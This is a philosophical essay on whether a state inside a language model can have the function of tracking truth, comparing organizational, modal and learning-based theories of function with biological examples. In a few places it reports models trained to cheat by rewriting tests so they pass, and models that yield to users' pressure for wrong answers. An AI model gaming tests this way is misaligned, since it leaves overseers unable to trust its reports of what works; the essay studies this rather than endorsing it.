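For networks, the best reply is to define goals by behavior. The mouse's score depends only on where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. Researchers could look inside the mouse for a state that varies with the cheese's position and steers the mouse. They could conclude that this state has the function of tracking the cheese, without having assumed that it represents anything. The same procedure would work for T. If truth predicts the model's answers better than approval or common text does,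 and correcting T makes the answers truer, then T has a truth-directed function in a system with the goal of giving true answers.

This answers the charge of circularity, but on such a definition even a thermostat has a goal, and its sensor has the function of tracking temperature. A defender can accept this, because a belief may require more than a truth-directed function.

A harder problem is that behavior often fits more than one goal. For an organism, Piccinini can appeal to what would happen to a population that stopped pursuing the goal. A network has no obvious equivalent, so its goal has to be whatever best predicts its behavior, and truth and approval predict it equally well on 960 of the 1,000 questions. Behavior alone can distinguish the two goals on the remaining 40, provided that someone knows the true answers. When no such questions are available, researchers may try to distinguish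 the goals as Højmark and colleagues did, by changing what the model has learned about its grader. The resulting change in behavior is easy to measure, but to conclude that the model was pursuing its grader's approval, researchers have to assume that it took the documents to be about its grader, which is an assumption about what the model represents.

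## Can a function come from helping to maintain a system?

The goal-contribution account has trouble identifying a network's own goal, because its behavior often fits more than one goal. The organizational account starts with systems that continue to exist only because of what they do. A part of such a system has a function if it helps to maintain the system and the system maintains it in return. The part needs no designer, user or history of selection. But T can have such a function only if it belongs to a system that maintains itself, and it is debatable whether any system containing a language model does.

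### A candle flame and a cell

A candle flame keeps itself burning by vaporizing wax, keeping the temperature high enough for combustion, and creating air currents that bring in oxygen and remove waste gases. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, call this kind of loop organizational closure. It helps explain why the burning continues. It also sets a standard that doesn't depend on any observer, because a flame that stopped doing any of these things would go out.

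However, nobody says that the parts of a flame have functions. Mossio and colleagues explain that a flame's chemicals, however varied, all feed into a single pattern, so none makes a distinct contribution. A living cell, by contrast, makes distinct structures that do different things. Its membrane keeps substances at the right concentrations, while its DNA provides the template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement.

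On their account, a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Contribution:** The part helps to maintain the system's organization.
- **Production:** The system's organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
- **Differentiation:** The system makes distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body builds and nourishes it, and the body also makes many other organs with other jobs.

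A part can meet the contribution condition without being indispensable. Blind people survive, but they have to find other ways of moving around and getting food. Mossio and colleagues call each such way of staying alive a regime of self-maintenance, and a part needs to be necessary only to the system's current regime. They therefore accept some functions that other philosophers reject. In regimes that include glasses or medicine, holding up glasses can be a secondary function of the nose, and making a noise that doctors can use may be a secondary function of the heart.

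The production condition excludes oxygen, food and gravity. Animals need them but don't make them, so Mossio and colleagues call them useful rather than functional. A part is dysfunctional if the system still makes and maintains it but it no longer performs its function.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, made the idea of a loop more precise. They define a constraint as something that channels a process while staying the same. El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, give the example of an enzyme, which speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Blood vessels are also constraints, because they direct the flow of blood and keep their shape while doing so.

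Over longer periods, constraints wear out. A cell replaces its enzymes with the help of ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, so the enzymes depend on the ribosomes. A set of constraints is closed when each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Something that supports the set without depending on it is not part of the closed set. *Functions, organization and etiology* (Mossio and Saborido, 2016) uses this kind of closure as the third condition, in place of differentiation.

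A language model's weights fit the definition of a constraint well. They channel the model's activity while it answers a question, and the activity leaves them unchanged. T therefore depends on the weights, and it could have an organizational function if it helped, even indirectly, to maintain them.

### Four systems that could contain T

T could belong to a chatbot, a network in training, a long-running agent, or a larger system that includes a company and its users.

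| System | Does T help maintain the system? | Does the system produce and maintain T? | Does the system make its own distinct parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with fixed weights | No | It produces T but doesn't maintain the weights | No |
| Network during training | No | Partly | Partly |
| Agent that keeps notes | It can | Not if the weights come from outside | Yes, its notes |
| Model, company and users | Yes, if T helps keep customers | Yes | Yes, but whether the whole is closed is disputed |

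The chatbot clearly fails the contribution condition. An answer uses electricity, processors and weights but does nothing to maintain them, and the server runs equally well whether T is right or wrong. The network has many specialized parts, but answering questions didn't make them. Within a conversation, the model's own words become part of its input, which creates a small loop. A model stuck on one phrase keeps the repetition going much as a flame keeps itself burning. But the repetition, like the flame, is a single pattern, and it doesn't maintain the weights. The chatbot would still fail the condition after more engineering, as long as its weights stayed fixed and other people ran the machine.

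Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, which they have since revised to cover newer systems, reach a similar conclusion about whether language models are autonomous agents. They use three conditions:

- **Individuality:** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** Its need to sustain itself makes some things good for it and others bad.
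- **Interactional asymmetry:** The system is the main source of its own interactions with its surroundings.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three. It makes its own membrane and chemical machinery, it needs sugar to maintain them, and it moves itself.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model lacks individuality because people keep it running. They add that it is hard to say whether the system would be the text passing through the network, the weights or the hardware. The model lacks normativity because nothing it does puts its existence at risk and its standard of success in training comes from outside. It partly meets the last condition. It waits for a prompt but then feeds its own output back into itself, and additions such as memory and tools let it do more on its own.

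In support, they say that a model can usually find its mistakes when asked but never does so unprompted. That is now out of date, because models trained to reason often correct themselves partway through an answer. This doesn't undermine their main point about norms, because a mistake still does the model no harm.

But a system can have parts with functions without being an agent. A heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood while its owner is unconscious. Language models' lack of individuality and normativity therefore matters for T, but how much initiative they take does not.

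### Networks that change themselves

During training, the weights do depend on the network's activity. If T improves the network's score, the training algorithm preserves or strengthens the tendency to produce T. Many training procedures also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, so a tendency that stops helping fades. Training therefore partly meets the production condition, and it resembles the process Shea describes, in which a disposition can last because of its results.

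But T doesn't help to maintain the system. If a network scores badly, the algorithm changes it, and training continues until the schedule ends or an engineer stops it. The algorithm, the scoring rule and the computers would still be there if T had never appeared.

Engineers can give a model a larger part in its own training. In Constitutional AI, one of the methods that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. It produces some of its own training data, although people still write the principles and run the computers. Engineers could also delete every network that scored badly. Each network's survival would then depend on its score, but the engineers would be the ones selecting and maintaining the networks.

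An agent that keeps notes comes closer. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a plain language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on written instructions and photographs. Suppose an agent has written itself two instructions, one to read its memory file before every task and another, stored in that file, to shorten the file every week. The agent would never see the second instruction without the first, and the file would grow too long to read if the agent didn't shorten it. Each instruction constrains the agent's behavior and depends on the other to remain effective, so together they form a small closure of constraints.

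T could help maintain this organization, for example by marking whether a note is out of date, so that the agent doesn't delete one it needs. But T still fails the production condition if someone else trained and stores the weights the agent uses, because the agent then depends on T without producing it, as an animal depends on oxygen.

With more engineering, an agent might retrain its own weights on the results of its work, earn money to pay for its servers, and repair its files. T and the agent would then help to maintain each other. The agent still wouldn't build its own processors the way a cell builds its own enzymes. But organisms also rely on things they don't make, and the definition of closure doesn't specify how much of its own support a system must provide.

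Supporters of organizational thinking disagree about how far it applies beyond living things. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, note that the purposes of ordinary artifacts, such as hammers and thermostats, come from users or designers. But they don't think internal purposes alone separate every organism from every possible machine. If the conditions concern how a system's parts depend on one another, it is hard to see why a machine could never meet them.

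### The model, the company and the users

The larger system already comes close to meeting the conditions. T helps a model give answers that customers will pay for, and the company uses the money to store the weights, run the servers and train the model further. The company also has many distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

It is less clear whether this system is closed. Mossio and Saborido say that the organizational account might apply to social organizations, and the example of the nose and glasses already involves things that people make for one another. Mossio and Bich would extend closure more readily to symbioses and ecosystems than to anything outside biology. A company is a borderline case because its members are alive but its contracts and computers are not. The customers support the company, but most of them would get along without it, so they may fall outside the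 closed system. More engineering wouldn't solve this problem, because it concerns the definition of closure.

A company can also replace its models, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This needn't prevent a model's states from having functions while the company relies on them. The company has moved to a different regime of self-maintenance, as a person does after losing their sight.

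But if T has a function for this reason, T has that function as a part of the company. It may have no function within the model alone, just as the sound of the heart may have a function only in a society with doctors.

### Useful, functional or truth-directed?

Even if T meets all the conditions, its function may not be to track truth. Artiga and Martínez point out in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* that the definition implies only that a part has a function, without specifying which one. The natural way to fill this gap is to identify the function with whatever effect completes the loop by helping to maintain the system.

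Suppose the company's customers share the raters' opinions. T then best maintains the company by marking opinion, so this is its function on the organizational account, as it is on the propensity account. Because the company maintains T in return, T has a function and is not merely useful, but that function is not truth-directed.

The result is different when the system's survival depends on the facts themselves. Imagine an agent that retrains its own weights and stores them on a disk with its notes. Every night it copies everything to a second disk, replacing the previous copy. The log always records success, but one copy in ten is unusable. If T marks whether the log records success, the agent never detects a bad copy, so it has a 10 percent chance of losing everything when the main disk fails. If T marks whether the copy is usable, the agent redoes any bad copy and the risk almost disappears.

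In this agent, T has the function of tracking a fact because accuracy helps to maintain the agent. If the agent instead ran on rented weights, accuracy would help it just as much, but T would be useful without having that function.

Such a function might be narrow. The agent's survival depends on whether its copies work but probably not on whether it is right about the capital of Poland, so the example gives no reason to think that T's function is to track truth in general. Burge's distinction between practical success and accuracy also still applies, because an agent that overestimated its abilities might find more customers and last longer.

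### Norms from present organization

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, want to rebuild teleosemantics on this foundation. They ask what the rest of an organism now relies on a part to do, rather than what selection favored. The liver and lungs, for example, need the heart to pump at a rate that suits what the body is doing. This reliance sets a standard for the heart that doesn't come from its evolutionary history.

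They extend the idea from organs to behavior. Each repetition of a habit makes the next one easier, so the habit maintains itself, somewhat as a river deepens its bed. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but that a large web of interdependent habits gives an animal a way of life to maintain, beyond bodily survival. Particular goals fit into this web. For example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favorite glass has to find both. If there is no ginger ale in the refrigerator, they may try a shop or a café. If every option fails, they have to give up the drink and perhaps find another way to feel at home.

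On this view, an error is a breakdown in coordination between actions, or between an action and a larger goal. Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. The reach is a mistake because it doesn't fit the infant's goal of getting the toy, and we can recognize this without knowing what evolution selected reaching for.

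T could be subject to a similar standard. Suppose an agent writes a program, tests it, and publishes it if T indicates that the tests passed. Publishing relies on T, so if T is wrong, the agent's actions no longer fit its goal of publishing a program that works.

Barandiaran and Rama would probably not count this as a genuine error by the agent. They hold that failure must have consequences for the system itself, and that machines typically fail only at goals their designers attributed to them. In an earlier outline, *An organismic path for teleosemantics from biological to cognitive autonomy* (2021), Rama and Barandiaran also required that the organism be able, at least potentially, to detect and correct its own errors. An agent that had to maintain itself might meet the first requirement, since a bad decision could end its existence.

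Coordination also doesn't always require truth. If an agent's goal is to write answers that its raters will approve, a T that marks the raters' mistaken opinions fits with everything else the agent does. Barandiaran and Rama say they are concerned with the purposive side of teleosemantics and want their view to be compatible with different theories of what states are about. Their proposal could therefore explain, without a history of selection, how T can fail, but it needs a further theory to explain why failing would mean being false.

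### Is the account historical after all?

Artiga and Martínez argue that the organizational account depends on history too. They begin with traits that help only the next generation. Sperm appears to have a function, as do the calls with which greylag geese stop their young from trying to fly too early. But neither helps keep the animal that produces it alive, so both seem to fail the contribution condition.

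In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011), Saborido, Mossio and Moreno had answered that the relevant system can include parent and offspring. Sperm helps to maintain this longer-lived system, which produces more sperm.

Artiga and Martínez reply with the example of a donkey's semen. A particular batch may help to produce a foal, but the foal doesn't maintain that batch. The batch exists because earlier semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce. Any function it has therefore depends on what earlier semen did, which is the kind of fact on which historical theories base functions. They use "historical" in a broad sense that includes the selected-effects account but doesn't require selection. The only alternative they see is to treat all the semen in a line of donkeys as a single scattered object. That would make a man's sperm the same thing as his father's, although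 their hearts are separate things.

Artiga and Martínez then extend the argument to hearts. The hearts of earlier donkeys also helped to maintain the line, which went on to produce new hearts. They see no principled reason to derive the function of semen from the line but that of hearts from the individual. If both come from the line, a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, and the organizational account loses its supposed advantage of tying functions to what parts do now.

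Mossio and Saborido accept that functions explain why parts exist, but deny that the explanation has to appeal to the past. A heart keeps the lungs alive, and a moment later the lungs keep the heart alive. In real time this is a chain of events, and it becomes a loop only when biologists treat the earlier and later hearts as the same heart and ignore when each event happened. Biologists can describe parents and offspring in the same way, as one organization whose pattern repeats. Mossio and Saborido say that observing such a loop takes time, but that a part doesn't need time to acquire its function. In their view, even an effect that occurred only once in the history of life could be a function.

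This reply works better for hearts than for semen. A heart's pumping helps keep that same heart alive, which helps explain why the heart is still there, whereas a batch of semen never benefits from what it does. Ignoring time also leaves open whether a loop exists at a given moment because its parts have already maintained each other, because they will, or because they would. Mossio and Saborido allow all three readings. The first makes their account resemble the selected-effects account without the selection, and the others bring it closer to the propensity account.

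Artiga and Martínez's argument is strongest when applied to a company's series of models. T may help one model earn money that the company spends on training a successor with a similar state, but T does not maintain itself in doing so. If the successor's state has a function on its first day because T was useful, that function depends on history, as the semen's function does.

An agent that maintains its own weights is more like an animal with a heart, since T would help preserve the agent's ability to produce T. The dispute would still matter for a chance duplicate of the agent. On Mossio and Saborido's view, T could have a function in the duplicate from the start, because the right relations of dependence would already be in place. If Artiga and Martínez are right that the account makes functions depend on the past, T would have no function until it had helped maintain the duplicate at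 least once.

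## What makes a state wrong, if not its history?

A state can have the function of tracking truth only if it can fail to track it. The selected-effects account seems to allow for this easily, because past selection fixed the function and nothing the state does now can change that. The other accounts base a thing's function on what it does or tends to do now, which leaves less room for failure. In the invented example, suppose T matches the raters' opinions on all 1,000 questions and is therefore wrong on 40. If T's function is whatever T now tends to do, then its function is to mark rater opinion, and none of those 40 answers counts as a mistake.

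*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online forum dialogue between speakers called John and Steve, raises this problem for interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do and represent. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse at night, because the brain state that usually responds to horses has responded to a cow. If a state represents whatever it responds to, this one represents "horse or cow at night", and it was correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. John points out that researchers often look for a state that is active if and only if horses are involved. A network's real horse state could fail that test because the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the state has several meanings.

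### What is typical of the kind

Boorse judges whether a thing is defective by comparing it with others of its kind. According to Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* (Philosophy of Science Association, *PSA 2018*), Boorse identifies an organ's function with its typical contribution to survival and reproduction among members of the same species, sex and age group. On this view, a heart that can't pump is defective because hearts in that group typically can.

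Neander objected that a disease can spread to nearly everyone. If most people went blind, blindness would be typical, and on Boorse's definition nobody's eyes would be defective. Boorse replied that we should judge what is typical over a long period. If the earth went dark for two days and most people couldn't see, seeing would still be a normal function of the eye. He suggested more than "a lifetime or two", perhaps thousands of years.

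Boorse's standard is little help with T. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so every copy has the same tendency to give the false answer on the 40 questions. Neander's epidemic is therefore the normal case for language models. Considering a longer period doesn't help, because the copies have made these errors since release. Boorse's standard would count only damage to particular copies as a defect. If one server loaded a corrupted file and T became unreliable there, that T would be defective compared with the others.

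A wider comparison class would give different verdicts, but the choice of class seems arbitrary. Suppose ten companies each have a model, and seven of those models answer one of the 40 questions correctly. T would be defective compared with chatbots in general. If the companies withdrew those seven models for good, T would eventually stop being defective, even though neither T nor the question had changed.

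Garson thinks Boorse's reply also gives up the main attraction of Boorse's account. Boorse had argued that if lions sprang into existence, their organs would have functions despite having no history. But these lions would have no long period in which anything was typical of them. A defender of Boorse can answer that the past determines only what is normal, while a function is only a contribution to a goal. Boorse accepts that a heart unable to pump doesn't have the function of pumping and merely falls short of what is normal for hearts. This answer keeps history out of the definition of function, but it doesn't help T, because T would have no truth-directed function to fail at on the 40 questions.

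Some philosophers who follow Cummins have suggested that people's wishes set the standard, so a part malfunctions when it can't do what people want from it. Garson replies that he would like his hands to have retractable metal claws, but his hands aren't malfunctioning without them. A wish would have to come with a reasonable expectation, and he argues that only the way hands usually work could justify that expectation. For artifacts, a company's promise could also justify an expectation. Users might reasonably expect T to be right on the 40 questions because the company advertised the model as accurate. But a promise is also a fact about the past, and it sets a standard for the product without showing that any particular state inside it has failed.

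### Sorting states into kinds

To compare a thing with others of its kind, we need a way to decide what belongs to the kind. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, argues that this makes the selected-effects account circular. On that account, a heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, so we need to know which earlier things were hearts. Nanay considers three ways of deciding this.

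Organs are usually sorted into kinds by function, so something counts as a heart if its function is to pump blood. This is circular in an account that also uses those kinds to explain functions. Shape and size don't work either, because a badly malformed heart is still a heart, and the hearts of different species look very different. The remaining option is common descent, but an eagle's wings and the forelegs of ancient amphibians have a common ancestor, so sorting by descent would put them in one kind and give the wings the function of crawling.

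One could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay objects that how recent they must be depends on the organ. The eyes of the eagle and the amphibian seem to belong to one kind, even though they are as far apart in time as the forelimbs. The difference is that selection kept favoring eyes for the same thing but began to favor forelimbs for something new, so deciding which ancestors are recent enough again relies on the notion of function.

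Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied that the account can refer to the lineage a particular heart came from without first classifying the lineage's members as hearts. Nanay answered that nobody can pick out the lineage without sorting its members into kinds.

Neander and Rosenberg's reply works well for whole networks, because a company can record which weights file came from which. Copies of a single file are also easy to sort, since they are identical. Finding T in an earlier version of the model is harder. If researchers look for a state that marks the same thing, they assume what they want to explain. They could look for the same pattern of numbers, but such patterns shift even within one model, as Poulis and colleagues found when they added a short question to a statement. Tracing the weights through training raises the problem of the eagle's wing. Fine-tuning might turn a state that marked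 common text into one that marks rater opinion. Researchers would have to decide whether this is an old state with a new function or a new state, and that decision affects whether the rewards of pretraining count toward what T is for.

In *Malfunctions*, Davies (2000) attacks the selected-effects account's explanation of malfunction, which its supporters consider its greatest strength. They hold that a defective heart keeps its function because ancestral hearts succeeded at pumping. Davies replies that selection favored only the hearts that could pump. If success at pumping defines the kind, a heart that can't pump doesn't belong to it and has no pumping function that it could fail to perform. Similarly, when selection favors dark wings in a moth population, a pale moth isn't a dark moth with malfunctioning wings.

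Defenders of the account can say that a heart that once pumped joined the kind then and has stayed in it, but hearts that were defective from the start are harder to include. If training strengthened T because it marked truth, T's errors on the 40 questions are more like the skipped beats of a heart that generally works than like defects of this sort. T never answered those questions correctly, but it is a single tendency that the model uses on all 1,000 questions, and it has the capacity to get most of them right. Davies's argument therefore has less force against T than against organs that never worked, although it does show that a history of selection doesn't automatically explain failure.

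### What the state would contribute

Nanay's own theory avoids kinds altogether. A trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. More exactly, trait x has the function F when

- there are fairly similar possible situations, other than the actual one, in which x does F and this increases the organism's fitness, and
- some of them are more similar to the actual situation than any in which x does F without increasing fitness.

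A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help its owner. The same is true of Swampman's heart, and neither case depends on any other heart. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) considers someone whose fitness would increase if wiggling their ears killed every approaching predator. He says this isn't a function of the ears, because the situation in which it happens is too different from the actual one.

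To apply the theory to T, we can replace fitness with staying in service, as the propensity account did. At the firm whose customers check the facts, correcting T on the 40 questions would raise the chance of renewal. T therefore has the function of marking truth on those questions and fails to perform it, so the errors are malfunctions. At the firm whose customers share the raters' opinions, the same correction would lower the chance of renewal, so T isn't malfunctioning there. The modal theory gives a clear answer in both cases, while the propensity account was unclear.

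But the answer depends on which situations count as similar enough. Customers would also be more likely to renew if T marked which shares will rise next week, but failing to do so is hardly a malfunction. Some of the 40 questions may resemble this case, because their answers depend on evidence that nobody has collected. For others, the model may already have learned the relevant facts, so a small change to the weights would correct T. Nanay accepts that the relevant range of situations depends on what the investigator is trying to explain. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the model and the world and still disagree about whether T had malfunctioned. That is tolerable for a tool but strange for a belief, since whether a belief is false doesn't depend on who is studying it.

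Nanay limits the theory to representations that guide action directly, such as those of a cup's position, size and weight when someone reaches for it, and doesn't apply it to beliefs. He notes that a belief about the differences between two brands of phone can't have contributed to any ancestor's fitness, and he isn't sure that beliefs have the function of indicating anything. His theory might cover a state that guides a robot's arm, but he offers no support for extending it to a state that marks whether Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

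Hundertmark (2023) raises a broader difficulty in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*. He argues that theories of content without history all rely on dispositions, which need a suitable setting to take effect. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. His main targets are Nanay and Timothy Schroeder. On Schroeder's theory, functions come from regulation, like that which keeps body temperature steady, and a state represents something only if some system is disposed to change the state when the two don't match.

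Hundertmark asks whether the disposition depends on the actual setting or on standard conditions. A blindfolded person's visual system can't correct its states to match the room. If the actual setting counts, those states lose their content when the blindfold goes on, which is implausible. If standard conditions count, something has to determine which conditions are standard, and Hundertmark argues that the most plausible candidates are design and past selection.

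The same choice arises when an agent checks its answers with a search tool and the tool stops working for an hour. Either T has no content during that hour, or it keeps its content because a working search tool is normal for this agent. The obvious reason to call it normal is that developers built or trained the agent to use one. That reason depends on the agent's history, although on less of it than the selected-effects account needs. We would have to know how the agent was meant to work, but not what training had rewarded T for.

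Garson makes a similar charge against the propensity account, which holds that an animal's old habitat remains its natural one for a while after a sudden change. If the Arctic ice melted, a polar bear's thick fur would still be suited to its natural habitat. Garson suspects that "natural habitat" means the place where the animal recently did well. The propensity account can still give a function to a new trait, such as a beetle's first mutation for resisting a pesticide, but only because beetles already have a past. For the same reason, a new state in an established model could have a function immediately, while the states of a duplicate that arose by chance might not.

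### Errors that the system can detect

A commenter on the forum dialogue proposed a simpler test, in which mistaking the cow for a horse is an error if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who confidently expects to see a horse when they shine a flashlight on the animal will be wrong. Someone who thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely may have a state that means "horse or cow at night". This test needs no selection history and could be applied to T. On one of the 40 questions, researchers could test what the model predicts would happen if someone looked up the answer in a reliable archive. If it predicts that the archive would confirm its answer, T is working as a mark of truth and is wrong. If it predicts that the archive would contradict its answer but the raters would approve of the answer, T marks opinion.

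Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, builds a full theory on a similar idea. He starts from a problem with Dretske's view, which holds that learning gives a state the function of indicating whatever it indicated during learning. The view would give each state a definite content if the state had to match that content perfectly during learning, but real learners make mistakes throughout. Once imperfect matches count, many contents fit equally well. For example, a bird's state might have indicated houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks, all to some degree.

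On Buckner's theory, the content of a state is whatever property the system's error correction would probably make it track better in its environment, if the system revised it at all. Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. From past experience it expects quacking and feathers, and neither appears. The animal detects the mismatch and adjusts, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking and less to shape. It can do this without knowing what a duck really is, because it compares its expectations only with what it perceives. Over many such adjustments, its state comes to respond more reliably to ducks.

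On this theory, a learner can misapply a concept before it has finished learning it. Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger at the zoo a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her past tied her concept to cats alone. But she would predictably learn the difference, so her concept already meant *cat*, and she had applied it wrongly. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets and never learns from the results has no content of this kind, though Buckner allows that evolution may give its states a simpler kind.

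A critic might object that any revision would then count as correct, since revision decides what the state is about. Buckner replies that a bad revision leads to more failed predictions and so tends not to last. What the state is about depends on where revision would settle. His definition also requires the error correction to be "properly functioning". A state shouldn't come to represent nonsense just because a bug in the learning process pushed it that way. But calling it a bug assumes that the learning process has a function, so part of the original question remains.

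The philosopher Mark Bickhard has long defended a related view, that the simplest representations are indications that some interaction is possible in the present situation. If an organism tries the interaction and it fails, the indication was false, and the organism can detect this without an observer to interpret the result. He argues that a system can't learn from errors it can't detect. For Bickhard, the failed interaction is enough to make the state false, whereas Buckner also needs the probable course of later learning to determine what the state was about. Because Bickhard derives functions from self-maintenance, his account would also rule out functions in a chatbot that does nothing to maintain itself.

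Both philosophers make error depend on what a system can do with the results. *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* separates error from function more sharply. It argues that organisms' mistakes are not just a kind of malfunction and are largely independent of the debate over functions. If the same is true of networks, a model could be mistaken about the 40 questions even if T had no function, but this would not show that T is *for* tracking truth.

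### A model with fixed weights

Pretraining corrects a language model's predictions against the actual text, and Buckner counts networks that learn this way among the systems his theory could cover. But these are errors in predicting text, so revision leads toward whatever predicts text best. On the 60 popular myths, more pretraining would keep T close to the common answer. In the forum dialogue, Steve similarly argues that a language model may be predicting its text well when it writes that the earth is flat, and so may not be wrong by its own standards.

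Scores from raters or checking programs don't solve this problem for Buckner. He excludes learning in which an outside source supplies the right answer, because that source has already done the work that a theory of content should explain. A program that checked every answer made the best case for a truth-directed function on the selected-effects account, but on Buckner's theory it can't ground content, however accurate it is, unless the system comes to do the checking itself.

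Once the model is in service and its weights are fixed, it resembles the frog. It will give the same false answer in a million conversations, and nothing that happens in them will change T. If T keeps its content because the company could resume training, then the ability to correct T belongs to the company and the model together. If the ability has to belong to the model alone, the blindfold problem returns, because T loses its content on the day the company freezes the weights, even though T itself does not change.

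### Corrections within a conversation

A model with fixed weights can still change its answer partway through a conversation, for example by detecting a mistake in a sum and redoing it. This is a real response to error, but a temporary one, because the tendency that produced the first answer is still there in a new conversation.

Changing answers is also not the same as correcting them. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

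(1 − a) × c − a × d

The invented model starts with 960 right answers out of 1,000, so a is 0.96, and review improves its accuracy only if c is more than 24 times d. If the model makes 1 percent of its right answers wrong, it loses about 10 of them and must correct at least 10 of its 40 errors to make up for the loss.

Experiments suggest that what a model revises toward depends heavily on its instructions. In Naveed and Fain's study, a model usually resisted users who pressed it to accept wrong answers if its instructions put accuracy first, but rarely resisted if they put agreement first. On Buckner's theory, content depends on where revision would settle, which in this study depended on the prompt.

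A model can also detect an error in one setting without correcting the tendency behind it, as Slocum and colleagues' model did with its implanted false law of gravity. Both studies tested how models respond to outside pressure or planted falsehoods, not how often they find their own ordinary mistakes. Models trained to reason at length may find those mistakes more easily.

### An agent that runs tests

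An agent that writes a program and runs it comes closer to meeting Buckner's conditions. It expects the tests to pass, sees one fail, and changes the program. The test result comes from running the code, and nobody has to tell the agent what its states should have represented. If the agent also writes down what went wrong and reads the note before its next task, the correction outlasts the conversation. The weights are still fixed, so T may not improve. But Buckner assigns contents at the level of the whole animal, and the whole agent, including its notes, does improve. The agent can also detect error in Bickhard's sense, because it can discover that an interaction it expected to succeed has failed.

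An agent can correct only errors that affect what it observes, so what its states come to track depends on which errors it can detect. In the earlier backup example, the log always records success, although one copy in ten is unusable. If the agent reads only the log, its predictions never fail, and T comes to mark what the log records. If it tries to restore each copy, about one attempt in ten will fail, and T can come to mark whether copies are usable.

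An agent can also remove an error signal without correcting the error. In the systems Buckner describes, learning serves to control incoming signals as well as to predict them. An agent that predicts its tests will pass can make that prediction true by repairing the program or by rewriting the tests. The models that Redwood Research trained to cheat learned to rewrite the tests. In such an agent, revision would settle on whatever makes the tests pass, and a state that marked "the tests will pass" would be correct even when the program was broken.

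An experiment on ravens suggests how to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Ravens guard their food more carefully when another raven is watching. Skeptics argued that they might be responding only to the direction of the other bird's gaze, without representing that it can see. In 2016, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner taught ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. The ravens later hid their own food beside an open peephole, with recorded raven sounds coming from the other side but no other bird in view. They behaved as if another raven were watching, even without a gaze to respond to. Buckner takes this as evidence that they represented seeing, because they used a new sign of it without further training.

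Researchers could run a comparable experiment on an agent. They would let it learn from a few crash reports that a program can fail after passing every test, and then show it a different kind of evidence, such as an output file of an impossible size. An agent whose state is about whether the program works should withhold the program even though the tests have passed. If the state is only about passing tests, the file should make no difference.

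## What if the training history is unknown, disputed or irrelevant?

Researchers could give an agent the ravens' test without knowing its training history. But on the selected-effects account, T's function depends on what training favored. Outsiders often can't find that out, and some networks never had the usual training.

### Unknown and absent histories

On the selected-effects account, a secret training history fixes T's function even if nobody can discover it. Similarly, archaeologists have dug up more than a hundred hollow bronze dodecahedra from Roman times, and nobody knows what they were for, but they presumably had a function because somebody made them for a reason. Swampman is different because no selection took place, so there is no selection history to discover.

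Like the archaeologists, most people who use a language model don't know its history. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes that developers may withhold their training data even when they publish a model's weights, because they fear copyright claims or want to keep an advantage over competitors. Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026) cites a count in which over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, had no documented parent model.

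Suppose someone downloads the model in the invented example and finds that T agrees with human opinion on all 1,000 questions. Whether its 40 false answers are successes or failures depends on how the model was scored in training, which they can't tell from the download. T's behavior is some evidence, since things usually do what they were selected to do. But anyone who always inferred function from behavior would never find a malfunction, so they also need separate evidence about the training.

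The rival accounts depend on other facts instead of the training history, and these can be just as hard to get. To apply the propensity account, for instance, an outsider has to know why customers keep using the model, and companies rarely publish that. Users' goals are often easier to establish, because researchers can ask users about them.

### How tests of origin work

Researchers can recover part of a model's history from its weights. Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from separate sets of random numbers. Their method relies on many units in a layer being interchangeable. Reordering these units along with their connections leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Unit 17 in one model therefore should not particularly resemble unit 17 in another,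 unless the models share an ancestor or one descends from the other.

In the simplest version of the test, the researchers measure how closely two models match. They then shuffle the units of one model N times and count the number of shuffles, m, that match the other model at least as closely as the original order did. The chance that unrelated models would do so well is

p = (1 + m) / (N + 1)

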